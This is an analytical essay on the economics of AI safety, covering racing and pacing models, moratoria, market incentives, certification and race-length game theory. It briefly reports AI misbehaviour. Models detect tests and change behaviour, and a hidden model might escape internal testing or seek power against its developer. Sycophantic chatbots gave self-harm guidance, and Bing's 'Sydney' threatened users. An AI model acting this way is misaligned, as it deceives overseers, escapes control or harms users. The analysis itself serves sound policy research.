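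Labs that have already gone far past the threshold may prefer to race. With these figures, two tied labs would wait for safety only if they were less than about 1.2 years of full-speed progress above it. At that distance, safety would take 2.3 years to catch up, during which the labs' profits would stand still and the danger from their existing models would continue. Pacing can therefore be unprofitable for labs that start late, even if they would have kept to it from the beginning.

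### Hidden internal models

Pacing depends on each firm seeing what the other does, but a lab's best model may be unreleased. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. A rival sees a model only once it is deployed, which is also when it starts to produce profit and risk. A firm that starts racing in secret can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating when the lag is longer.

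Pacing fails at any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and is possible at any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. If the hazard is between the two and always stays below the upper cutoff, pacing is possible only up to a maximum lag. In the paper's example, with a constant hazard of 0.9, that maximum is about 0.61 units of time.

In the example with invented figures for a lab, where the hazard is 10% a year, the longest workable lag is about 7 months. At a hazard of 20%, the limit would rise to about 20 months, because racing after a breakdown would be worth less. At 6%, it would fall to about 7 weeks. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when pacing is only slightly better for the labs than racing.

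Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. An outside evaluator working inside the lab could report that progress; their example is METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The lab would give up some secrecy, but the arrangement could make its rival's restraint profitable. The lag also makes joint racing harder to rule out. When the firms start tied, joint racing is an equilibrium however long the lag and however high the hazard, because a firm that slows down alone does not lower the frontier.

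*Racing to Ruin* finds a similar result when news of a rival's decision to stop arrives after a random delay. If the news is slow enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, although neither would if it could see the other stop immediately.

In the September model, though, a hidden AI system is harmless until its release. A system that escaped during internal testing, or helped its developers build a more dangerous successor, would break that assumption. The firms would then face a danger their rivals could not yet see.

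### Safety that nobody pays for

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. Neither firm pays for safety research, so the model shows when waiting for safety is profitable, but not whether funding it is. Its formulas still allow a rough estimate of what faster safety progress would be worth. In the paper's example, raising the safety speed from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the value of joint pacing from 0.400 to 0.417, because the safety speed limits how fast pacing firms can grow. A pacing firm would pay up to 4% of its value for this increase, but it would prefer its rival to pay, since both would gain the same amount either way. Two racing firms would each gain about 5% and would have the same incentive to let the other pay.

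In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan assumes that labs must use computing power to gain some of their safety knowledge. Half of the usual rate of learning needs no dedicated computing power. The other half depends on the share of its chips that a lab gives to safety, with diminishing returns. Raising the share from 5% to 20% makes learning 1.5 times as fast. In Gan's scenario, three racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from an outside forecast. If every lab gave 25% of its computing power to safety, the chance would fall to 54%. If every lab slowed to the pace that is best for the labs as a group, it would fall to 4%. On these assumptions, safety research is a poor substitute for slowing down, though the sizes of these effects depend heavily on the scenario.

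Slowing down can increase total risk in Gan's model. Some of the danger comes from training stronger models and some from having a model of a given capability in use. Each extra month of delay brings enough safety knowledge to cut the hazard still ahead by about 8%, but it also adds a month of exposure to existing models. If safety research taught the labs nothing and all the danger came from models in use, a slower lab would run more risk. Fudenberg and Koh avoid this added risk by assuming that the threshold is completely safe. The firms in their model also know where the threshold is, whereas real labs would have to estimate it, and two labs with different estimates could each believe that the other was racing.

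Some advocates of racing argue that slowing down would also slow safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study and may need them as assistants. *Against racing to AGI* presents this argument before making its case against racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, if slowing down halved the safety speed to 0.25, pacing would still be worth 0.364 to each firm, compared with 0.345 for racing. Racing would become better for both only if the safety speed fell below 0.1, a fifth of its speed during a race. The argument is a stronger objection to a pause than to pacing, because firms that stop above the threshold rely on safety catching up while frontier development is stopped.

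### A disaster that ends everyone's profits

The case for restraint also depends on how much profit the firms would lose in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both would lose all future profits. If each disaster destroyed only half of the firms' profits, a constant hazard of 0.9 would have the same effect on their choices as one of 0.45. Because 0.45 is below the lower cutoff, the firms would race. A disaster that killed many people but left the industry standing might therefore do little to hold back a firm that cared only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that counting social losses as well would make pacing easier to sustain.

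Firms can also cooperate profitably while accepting a continuing risk of disaster. When a firm's own progress is worth enough to it, the two firms may earn more by taking turns than by pacing. One races above the threshold while the other waits, and then they swap. Each keeps to the arrangement because the other would respond to a breach by racing forever. The condition is that α exceeds the discount rate plus the hazard, which the invented figures for a lab satisfy easily (1.1 against 0.3).

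Even firms that stop may stop too late. In *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard comes only from developing the technology, so it disappears as soon as both firms stop for good. In one of its examples, two firms that would gain nothing by taking market share from each other stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. If they compete for market share, they may continue until it reaches 0.8, even though they can see each other perfectly.

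Gan finds a further gap between the labs' interests and the industry's. Each lab in his model can cause the catastrophe on its own, and it ignores the risk to its rivals. The labs also choose one level of research and keep it, so they can't restrain each other by threatening to race later. They get through the period he models in 18 months if they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule.

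### A moratorium in a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues similarly argue that countries could choose, out of self-interest, a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than people at almost all economically relevant tasks. In their model, two states each pause or race, and the result depends most on the harm from a disaster relative to the benefit of a safe win. Their formulas give the following outcomes for a contest where the loser gets nothing and luck plays a small part.

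| Cost of disaster (safe win = 1) | Two equally capable states | Leader with an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2.5 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Over a wide range of disaster costs, equally capable states need to trust each other, because each wants to pause only if the other does. That trust can become unnecessary when one state is ahead. At a cost of 5, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, since it will probably win anyway and fears disaster more than defeat. The laggard then prefers to pause too. A leader's pause doesn't guarantee that its rival will follow, however. At a cost of 2.5, the leader still pauses, but the laggard tries to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

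The model supports a milder policy than the word "moratorium" suggests. When both states pause, one of them still wins, with no risk of disaster, so pausing is closer to slow and completely safe development than to a lasting ban. Roussel and colleagues also assume that each state decides only once, so neither can respond after seeing what the other does.

The paper argues that a voluntary moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. Its evidence includes open letters, new government safety institutes and opinion polls. In one 2023 poll, 61% of Americans said that AI posed risks to humanity. But the paper cites no poll that repeats an earlier question, and none of its evidence quantifies how bad a government would consider a disaster. The evidence shows that some governments had begun to take the issue seriously by the end of 2023, but it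 is far from showing that any of them has crossed a threshold in the table.

The reasoning partly applies to companies, which can also lose from a shared disaster and prefer a joint slowdown. But shareholders' losses are limited, while a government may count the deaths of its citizens. The profit-seeking lab described earlier would double in value by winning and lose everything in a disaster, so its cost of disaster is 1. Two such companies would race in either column of the table.

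Companies have one advantage, since coming second in a market is usually less bad than being dominated by a hostile power. If the loser kept 30% of the winner's prize, the cost of disaster needed for two equally capable players to sustain a joint pause would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8. Two profit-seeking companies facing a cost of 1 could then both pause, though they would still need to trust each other.

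A lab's stated mission may lead it to give more weight to avoiding disaster, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cautions that the leading labs are private companies with an incentive to beat competitors and gain market share. Treating a lab as a single player also hides disagreements inside it. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this problem for states, where a party facing an election may favour a policy that harms the country later. Similarly, a chief executive who wants to pause may depend on investors who would rather race.

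## The case that the market rewards a reputation for safety

A third view of safety investment is that caution brings in customers, which would give investors less reason to resist it. On this view, a lab known for careful work sells more, hires better researchers and has an easier time with regulators, even if its rivals cut corners. Safety is then a product feature, like speed or accuracy, and competition pushes labs to offer more of it. This could happen without an agreement between labs or a fear of catastrophe. But buyers have to be able to tell a safe system from an unsafe one, and the market rewards only the kinds of safety they will pay for.

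### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the best-known advocate of this view. TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile, reports Amodei's argument that the company can start a "race to the top" on safety by how it competes. In his account, a lab first shows that it can be among the leaders while taking more care than the others. Customers, job applicants and regulators then favour it, and rivals must match its precautions or lose out. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay that doubts the idea, cites an Anthropic co-founder who considers starting such a race core to the company's mission.

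Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, argues that customers want safe products: "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" According to Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, she compares the company's reports on its models' limits and jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) to a carmaker's crash-test results. Buyers gain confidence from these reports and come to expect similar ones from other labs. A Fortune profile described Anthropic as "the AI company for business" and used the heading "Safety leads to sales".

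According to Briefly's article, more than 300,000 startups, developers and companies use Claude. That is evidence of demand for the product, but many of those customers may have chosen it for its coding ability or its price. Nobody asks for a product that is less safe, slower or more expensive, and the market rewards safety only if customers will give up some speed or money for it. Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei has talked about balancing safety against commercial pressure, which he would not need to do if every precaution paid for itself.

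A reputation for safety may also help a lab recruit. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) expect companies with better safety reputations to attract the best staff and the most customers. Their paper, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviews research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They base their expectation on surveys in which most people worry about AI risks and support work on safety, but these surveys don't show that engineers or customers choose a lab for its safety reputation.

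The public stands to gain more from a race to the top than the lab that starts it. Once rivals copy a precaution, the whole industry is safer, but the first lab no longer stands out. It still has to keep the precaution, since dropping it would drive customers away. Its early advantage therefore has to last long enough to recover the cost of going first.

Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, makes a broader version of the argument in *How profits can drive AI safety*. He points out that about five billion passengers a year board aeroplanes without worrying because decades of work have made flying safe. He also compares AI safety to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that lets companies do business online. Ralston runs a fund that invests in safety startups, so he has a stake in the conclusion. His examples also fit those startups better than they fit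 a lab. A firm that sells security tools earns money from every customer who worries about attacks, whereas a lab pays for its precautions and hopes that customers notice. Ralston accepts that profit alone is unlikely to deal with existential threats from AI.

### When a reputation is worth keeping

A firm may keep making a good product even if buyers cannot judge its quality before they pay. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler gave the classic explanation in 1981, and Carl Shapiro developed it in 1983. A firm keeps its quality high if cheating would cost it more in future profit than it saves now. Good quality therefore has to be profitable enough for the firm to fear losing its customers.

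Suppose that a firm with a high-quality product makes a profit of m per period, its margin. Cutting quality saves it a further s per period. Buyers notice after n periods and then leave for good. With a discount rate of r, keeping quality high forever is worth

m ÷ r,

and cutting it is worth

(m + s) × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ) ÷ r.

The first is at least as large as the second if

m ≥ s × ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1).

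The next table gives the margin a firm needs if it could save 20 per period by cutting quality.

| Periods before buyers notice | Margin needed, discount rate 10% | Margin needed, discount rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 29.8 |
| 10 | 31.9 | 103.8 |

If buyers notice after one period, a margin of 2 is enough to keep the firm honest. If they take five periods, the firm collects the saving five times before it loses anything, and the margin has to be 12.2. For an AI lab, the delay is short when a chatbot insults customers and may be very long when a model has a flaw that appears only in unusual conditions.

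Buyers discover some safety cuts only when something goes wrong. Suppose they have a fixed chance, q, of discovering a cut in each period. The required margin is then r × s ÷ q. With the same saving of 20 and a discount rate of 10%, the margin is 2 if discovery is certain, 10 if the chance is 20%, and 200 if the chance is 1%. A reputation therefore requires a much larger margin to protect customers against rare failures than against common ones.

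The condition also assumes that every customer leaves a lab caught lowering its quality. If switching is so expensive that the lab keeps half its profit after it restores its quality, the required margin doubles. Competition supports safety if labs compete on quality, but competing mainly on price can undermine it. When labs undercut one another, each future sale brings in less profit, so a lab has less to lose by disappointing its customers.

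### Safety work that made chatbots useful

A lab can benefit from safety work before it earns a reputation for safety if the work improves the product straight away. The main historical example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Amodei explained it to Fortune (2023), people say which of a model's answers is better, and the developer trains the model to do what they want.

Researchers developed RLHF as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. A language model trained only to predict the next piece of text may continue a question instead of answering it. RLHF makes the model more likely to answer. The training also reduces offensive replies, which can damage a company's reputation, but Delaney and colleagues consider the gain in helpfulness its largest commercial benefit. Customers could see that gain the first time they used the product, without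 knowing how the lab had made it safer.

Anthropic's variant, Constitutional AI, trains a model to follow an explicit set of principles, with an AI model judging the answers. Amodei told Fortune that written principles make it clearer what the model is doing and make the model easier to control. The method also relies less on human raters, so a lab can save money on feedback.

However, pleasing users is a different aim from protecting them. Chatbots often tell people what they want to hear, a fault known as sycophancy. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) warns that sycophancy makes users more satisfied but answers less reliable, and that some chatbots have even given guidance on self-harm. The paper describes the same incentive in social media, where companies earned more by holding people's attention than by serving their interests.

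Customers sometimes force a company to correct a fault. *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes a chief executive promising on a Sunday to work on fixes "asap, some today" after users complained. The essay adds that when one company solves a problem of this kind, its competitors come under pressure to solve it too. This is how advocates of a race to the top say it works, but the example only covers a fault that annoyed users enough to make them complain.

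RLHF is also limited by what researchers call the scalable oversight problem. As models take on harder tasks, people find it harder to tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. Customers face the same difficulty, so a company that cannot find a hidden flaw in a long program cannot reward the lab whose model avoided it. One proposed solution is debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods like RLHF over debate because the benefits of RLHF are quicker and more certain.

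### How customers pay for safety in Tsoy's model

Most businesses that use AI buy access to another company's model. Tsoy uses the example of travel agencies with chatbots to show how these businesses' losses from accidents can give a lab a reason to prevent accidents. The lab first decides how much safety data to train its model on. It then bargains with each agency over an access fee. Each agency can add safety training with its own data, and finally the agencies compete for travellers.

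An agency's cost for each sale is

a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b measures the extra cost of errors. The agency's own safety data is k and the provider's is n. The exponent β measures how quickly extra data prevents errors. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of the provider's data because that data fits the agency's work less closely than the agency's own.

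The agencies in Tsoy's main model bear the cost of accidents, so they will pay a higher fee for a safer AI model. If an agency and the provider have equal bargaining power, the provider receives half of any gain the agency makes from using the AI model. A provider that travellers have never heard of can therefore still profit from safety.

Competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. Suppose five agencies sell holidays whose similarity is 0.8, on a scale from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones, and β is 1. By Tsoy's formulas, each agency has about 1.9 times as much effective safety data as would be best for the industry. An agency with fewer errors has lower costs and takes business from the others. It gains those sales, but its rivals lose them, so they cancel out across the industry. If the agencies sold unrelated products,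 they would have no reason to overspend.

The excess of about 90% is measured only against what is best for the industry. Travellers benefit when lower costs reduce prices, and including that benefit cuts the excess to 9%. With only two agencies, safety would be about 6% below the level that is best for travellers and the industry together. None of these figures include the harm accidents do to travellers.

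More competition can reduce safety. With the same figures, going from two agencies to five lowers each one's effective safety data by about 20%, because each makes fewer sales and gains less from preventing errors.

The provider, by contrast, collects too little safety data, because it pays the whole cost and shares the gain. With a flat subscription, equal bargaining power, a ρ of 0.5 and agencies that still add some data of their own, it collects only about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. If it charges for each unit of text instead, it collects about an eighth in the example with five agencies. A usage charge raises the cost of every sale, so an agency loses more from it than the provider gains.

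The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates alone. A moderate legal minimum for the provider's safety data can therefore raise the industry's profits. But the provider may spend more than is best for the industry if it supplies so much data that the agencies add none, and the agencies compete fiercely.

Tsoy finds that a law making the provider responsible for part of the accident costs agencies already bear does not change safety investment, because the provider raises its fees to cover those costs. A new penalty can increase investment if better training would prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it may reduce investment by making the business less profitable.

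Tsoy's results support the claim that ordinary customers can pay for safety, but they don't test the race to the top. The main model has only one provider. Tsoy also sketches a model with several providers, but its simplest version assigns customers to them at random, so a lab doesn't win customers by being safer. Tsoy also assumes that AI doesn't let one agency drive the others out of business. Because the model leaves out catastrophes, its results apply only to errors that happen often enough for a company to measure them and predict how more data will reduce them.

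### The market for lemons

Unlike the agencies in Tsoy's model, real buyers often don't know how much a safer system will save them. The economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" describes what can go wrong. The name comes from used cars, where the seller knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon") but the buyer can't tell.

Suppose a careful AI system is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 85 to supply, while a careless one is worth 60 and costs 50. Buyers can't tell them apart and believe half of the systems are careful, so they will pay at most 80. The careful developer would lose 5 on each sale, so it leaves the market. Buyers then pay no more than 60, though they would pay more than 85 for a system they knew to be careful. With these figures, careful developers can stay only if buyers believe at least 62.5% of systems are careful.

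Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that an AI company that pays for safety teams and testing cannot charge more for its product, because its competitors make the same promises. Their clearest evidence comes from a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. Of these, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices would probably be more financially successful, but only 27% felt their firm had expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small, and it covers investors, who may know less about a product than the companies that use it every day.

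Public opinion gives the lemons argument some further support. In a 2025 Pew survey, 59% of Americans and 55% of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Any trust a careful lab has earned has not spread to the industry as a whole. But respondents judged companies in general, and a business customer may still trust one lab more than another.

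Publishing safety results should help a careful lab stand out, as Daniela Amodei's crash-test comparison suggests. But Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a lab that describes its system's weaknesses also reveals them to regulators, competitors and people who might sue it. A rival that publishes little avoids that risk. Buyers also have no independent check on what a lab reports about itself, whereas car buyers can rely on common safety standards and tests.

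### Certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify AI systems so that buyers can compare them. With a reliable yearly audit, buyers could notice a cut in quality after one year instead of five, which would lower the margin required by the reputation condition from 12.2 to 2. Certification would also address the lemons problem, since careful developers could charge for quality that buyers could now recognise.

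The proposal draws on two existing schemes. LEED, a rating system for green buildings, awards four levels of certificate, so a developer can start with a basic one and work towards a better one. SOC 2 is an auditing standard for how securely a company handles its customers' data. No law requires it, but it spread as large companies began to require audits from their suppliers. If large buyers of AI demanded safety certificates in the same way, a lab without one would lose sales.

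AI certificates have not had that effect so far. Papakonstantinou and colleagues scored ten AI governance schemes, including laws, technical standards and companies' own tools. Only one, the Swiss-based Digital Trust Label, received their top mark for giving buyers a usable signal. The scores are the judgements of people who advocate certification, but the result shows that a label can be available without mattering to the market.

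A certificate is only as reliable as the test behind it, and AI systems are becoming harder to test. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that advanced models can increasingly detect a test and change their behaviour, so they propose that certifiers also monitor systems in use. Delaney and colleagues note that a lab may design tests that its models can easily pass, and that an outside tester may do the same to win the lab's business. Independent certifiers with public oversight might avoid this.

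Even a good certificate for a product would not cover some of a lab's riskiest work. Customers have little reason to ask how a lab controls a more capable model that it uses only internally. An accurate certificate for the older product would not help if the internal model caused a disaster.

### Whether users trust or check

Buyers who can recognise safety still have to spend time or money checking for it. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) define trust as checking less often and study what happens when users can choose to do so. They use evolutionary game theory, in which people tend to copy strategies that have worked well for others. In their model, users decide whether to adopt an AI system and how closely to watch its developer, while developers decide whether to pay for safety.

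In the main example, a user and a developer interact for ten rounds. The developer earns 4 in each round that the user adopts its system, and safety costs it 0.5. An unsafe developer avoids that cost but pays a penalty of 0.1, such as a fine. A user who always checks tries the system once and leaves if it is unsafe. The developer's average payoff per round is as follows.

| | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
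|---|---|---|
| User always trusts | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| User always checks | 3.5 | 0.39 |

Cutting safety pays slightly better than investing in it if every user trusts the developer without checking, but it costs the developer almost all of its income if every user checks. Investing in safety pays better once more than about 11% of users check, so a small group of careful customers can protect everyone else.

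Each user, however, would rather leave the checking to others. A user gains 4 per round from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Checking reduces the user's payoff, so when the developer is safe, a user who never checks gets the full 4 while one who always checks gets less every round. If each check reduces the payoff by more than 0.72, always checking is worse than always trusting even when the developer is unsafe. Users can lose less by checking every round until the developer has been safe three times in a row and then checking a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, this cuts the loss from checking by more than half.

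Bashir and colleagues find three simple long-run outcomes that can be stable, meaning that the populations return to them after a small change.

| Long-run outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Users stay away and developers are unsafe | Unsafe systems do users more harm than good |
| Users adopt and developers are unsafe | Unsafe systems still benefit users, and the penalty is below the cost of safety |
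| Users adopt and developers are safe | The penalty is above the cost of safety |

In the third outcome, every user trusts developers without checking, so only the penalty prevents developers from cutting safety. This is a problem for the idea that reputation is enough, because the more trust a lab earns, the less its customers watch it and the more it could gain by cheating them. When unsafe systems are harmful and the penalty is high, the first and third outcomes are both stable. Users who check some of the time then make the populations more likely to reach the safe one.

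Low-cost checking can make up for a weak penalty, at least for a while. Bashir and colleagues ran simulations with the penalty at 0.1, far below the safety cost of 0.5. When checking cost little, vigilant users became common and all the developers soon built safe systems. At a checking cost of 0.5, the simulation cycled as users relaxed, developers cut safety and users started checking again. At a checking cost of 1, developers turned unsafe and users eventually stopped adopting AI.

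Safe development was more robust when users and developers learned from their own trial and error instead of copying others. Some users kept trying out checks, which made cheating riskier. In a version with more experimentation, 56% of developers still built safe systems even when a check cost half of what a safe system was worth to a user.

The game still makes safety easier for buyers to check than it is in the real market. A check in the game always reveals whether the developer was safe, whereas a company can test a real chatbot for months without triggering a rare failure. But the game may also understate the value of reputation, because it pairs users with developers at random, so an unhappy user can leave but cannot move to a safer lab. If users could switch easily, safe developers would gain the customers that unsafe ones lost, as the race to the top requires.

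### Which safety work customers see

Customers' reasons to care about safety research vary widely with the kind of research. Delaney and colleagues categorised 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, then assessed whether each category would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful. The table summarises the commercial case for most of the categories.

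| Kind of safety work | Share of papers | Commercial case |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 39% | More helpful products and fewer offensive answers |
| Interpretability (understanding a model's internal workings) | 24% | Helps with hiring and perhaps future rules, but most customers don't see it |
| Robustness in unfamiliar situations | 13% | Lets customers use AI where mistakes are expensive |
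| Safety evaluations | 11% | Gives regulators and customers evidence, though a failed test can hurt the lab |
| Reducing power-seeking | 4% | Weak, and could limit what a product can do |
| Honesty | 4% | More reliable answers |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe) | 3% | Little benefit to current products |
| Deliberately building misaligned models to study them | 1% | Weak, and could cause alarm or legal trouble |
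| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0% | Useful as AI agents spread, but hard to blame one lab for a failure |

Customers mostly notice safety work that affects the answers they read or prevents failures that embarrass a company. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users under the name "Sydney", which damaged the company's reputation within weeks of the launch. Better robustness could have prevented that, and it also lets a lab sell to hospitals or carmakers, which cannot accept frequent mistakes. Honest answers similarly appeal to anyone who uses AI for medical or financial work.

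The commercial case is weakest where safety makes a product less capable. Customers want AI agents that can carry out long plans with little supervision, but Delaney and colleagues note that the same abilities could let a system gain power against its developer's wishes. A lab that limits these abilities may lose sales now to prevent a harm its customers have never seen. Research on deliberately misaligned models could also count against a lab in court, since it might show that the lab knew about a danger before an accident.

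Interpretability fits this pattern less well. It made up almost a quarter of the papers, although most customers see little of it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, which may reflect its founders' interests more than market demand. The work also impresses researchers whom a lab hopes to hire, so a better reputation among them may justify the expense even if customers' opinions would not.

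The share of papers on a topic is only a rough guide to spending on it. A lab may keep robustness research secret so that attackers can't learn from it, and one interpretability project may cost more than several papers on human feedback. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to continue neglecting research on safety by design, deliberately misaligned models and interactions between AI systems unless outsiders paid for it. Their count of papers ends in July 2024, and the AI security incidents of 2026 may have given labs a stronger commercial reason to study how groups of agents behave.

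## Whether the benefits of safety arrive before the race is decided

In the break-even example, the risk of losing the race before safety brings any benefit was a fixed yearly chance of dropping out. But the length of the race also affects which strategies succeed. A lab that cuts safety can win a short race before its carelessness harms it, whereas in a long race the labs depend on years of ordinary sales and have time to respond to each other.

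### A race run in rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two labs racing for a final prize, B. In each round of development, they also share a market worth b for the products they have built so far. A safe lab pays a cost c per round and moves at speed 1, so it needs W rounds to finish. An unsafe lab avoids the cost and moves at a speed s greater than 1, so it needs only W ÷ s rounds. The first lab to finish takes the whole prize, and labs that finish together split it.

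A lab that cuts safety in every round has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Customers may also find out in any round that a lab is unsafe, and it then sells nothing that round.

Each lab follows one of three strategies. It can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be conditionally safe, which means starting out safe and then copying whatever the other lab did in the previous round. (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses the same three and adds a fourth.)

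Strategies spread by imitation. Han and colleagues imagine a population of 100 labs that race in pairs. From time to time, one lab compares its payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (the other's payoff − its own))).

β sets how strongly a difference in earnings affects whether one lab copies another. When β is 0.1, as in most of the paper's examples, a lab earning 50 will copy a lab earning 60 about 73% of the time. Labs also occasionally try a different strategy at random. In a large population, imitation favours whichever of two strategies earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to use either.

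### When the prize is close

In a short race, the prize per round (B ÷ W) is so much larger than b that product sales and safety costs hardly affect a lab's payoff. The table leaves them out and gives the average payoff per round, in units of B ÷ W.

| | Other lab is safe | Other lab is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe lab** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Unsafe lab** | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s ÷ 2 |

Two unsafe labs split the prize just as two safe labs do. They reach it s times sooner, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − p. Universal safety therefore gives the higher payoff if

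1/2 > (1 − p)s ÷ 2, which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/s.

Imitation favours safety only if the top row has the larger sum:

1/2 + 0 > (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s ÷ 2, which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If cutting safety makes a lab 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the labs earn more if all of them are unsafe, and unsafe development spreads. Above 78%, they earn more if all are safe, and safety spreads. Between the two thresholds, the labs face a dilemma, because they would all earn more by being safe but imitation makes them unsafe.

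At a risk of 60%, for example, safe labs racing each other earn 0.5. A lone unsafe lab among them earns 0.6, so others copy it. Once all are unsafe, each earns only 0.3. They rarely switch back to being safe, because a lone safe lab loses every race and earns nothing.

With s at 1.5, the game in the table is a prisoner's dilemma for risks between 33% and 67%, and a stag hunt above 67%. At a risk of 75%, a lab does better by being safe only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that its rival will be safe too.

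Conditional safety helps little in a short race. By the time a conditionally safe lab responds, its rival is already slightly ahead, and, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, the smallest lead wins the whole prize. Having a disaster harm both labs doesn't change the thresholds either, because a safe lab that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose.

Adding labs widens the range of risks over which the dilemma holds. With three labs, imitation favours safety only above a risk of 88%, and with five only above 94%, because one unsafe lab can beat all the safe ones. The threshold above which labs do better if all of them are safe stays at 33%.

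That lower threshold depends on how Han and colleagues count payoffs. They average over rounds, so a prize that arrives 1.5 times sooner counts as worth 1.5 times as much. If labs cared only about the size of the prize, they would do better if all were safe at any risk above zero, but imitation would still favour unsafe labs up to a risk of 67%. The finding that careful labs do worse in a short race is therefore more robust than the finding that all labs should sometimes be careless.

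### When the prize is far off

In a long race, labs earn most of their money from products along the way. The next table shows the results of Han and colleagues' formulas for races of different lengths. The calculations use a market worth 4 per round, a safety cost of 1, and a prize of 10,000, with unsafe labs 1.5 times as fast and no chance that anyone detects unsafe work.

| Rounds to the prize | Total product sales as a multiple of the prize | Risk above which universal safety pays better | Risk above which imitation favours conditional safety | Risk above which imitation favours constant safety |
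|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 34% | 77% | 78% |
| 2,500 | 1 | 40% | 62% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 45% | 44% | 68% |
| 1,000,000 | 400 | 50% | 25% | 64% |

Conditional safety benefits most from a longer race. A lab that is always safe gives up market share to an unsafe rival in every round, whereas a conditionally safe lab loses ground once and then matches the rival's speed. Two conditionally safe labs stay safe throughout because neither acts unsafely first. In these figures, the dilemma disappears for conditional safety once product sales over the whole race reach nearly four times the prize.

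The lowest thresholds, however, depend on the model's generous assumption that a conditionally safe lab runs no risk of disaster when it retaliates by cutting safety. If it ran the same risk as its rival, the thresholds for conditional safety would be 78%, 73%, 65% and 50%. A long race would then shrink the dilemma but not quite remove it. Han and colleagues get the same 50% threshold for very long races when a disaster at one lab also ruins the other.

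In the repeated game in RAND's report, ordinary profits also mattered more when AGI was further away. But a real lab with large and growing sales could still behave as if the race were short if it believed that the winner would soon take a prize worth many times those sales.

### When enforcing safety lowers welfare

Han and colleagues argue that regulation can do harm if it forces labs to be safe when the risk is low. In a short race with a 10% risk, unsafe labs earn 0.675 each and safe ones earn 0.5, so a rule that made everyone safe would cut the labs' payoff by about a quarter.

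In a long race, labs can be too cautious even without regulation. At a 40% risk, two safe labs earn 1 each per round and two unsafe labs earn 1.2 each, yet imitation favours conditional safety. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking in this case. Monitoring makes labs even more cautious. If unsafe labs have a 50% chance of being caught in each round, imitation favours constant safety at any level of risk, even though two unsafe labs would earn 1.35 each at a 10% risk.

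Monitoring has much less effect in a short race, because a lab that is caught loses one round of sales and keeps its chance at the prize. To be effective, a penalty would have to reduce that chance. At a 60% risk of disaster, for example, imitation would favour safety only if unsafe labs faced a further 45% chance of forfeiting the prize.

"Welfare" in this model means the average payoff of the labs and leaves out everyone else, so the argument against regulation applies only when disasters harm no one but the developers. If each disaster harmed the public as much as it harmed the lab, the risk above which universal safety is better would fall from 33% to 17% in a short race. In a very long race it would fall from 50% to 25%. Imitation also starts to favour conditional safety at 25%, so labs would no longer be too cautious.

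### Labs with unequal connections

In the original model, any lab can race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places labs on a network where each races only its neighbours. Giving every lab four neighbours on a grid changes little. But unsafe development becomes much less common on scale-free networks, where most labs have a few connections and a few hubs have very many.

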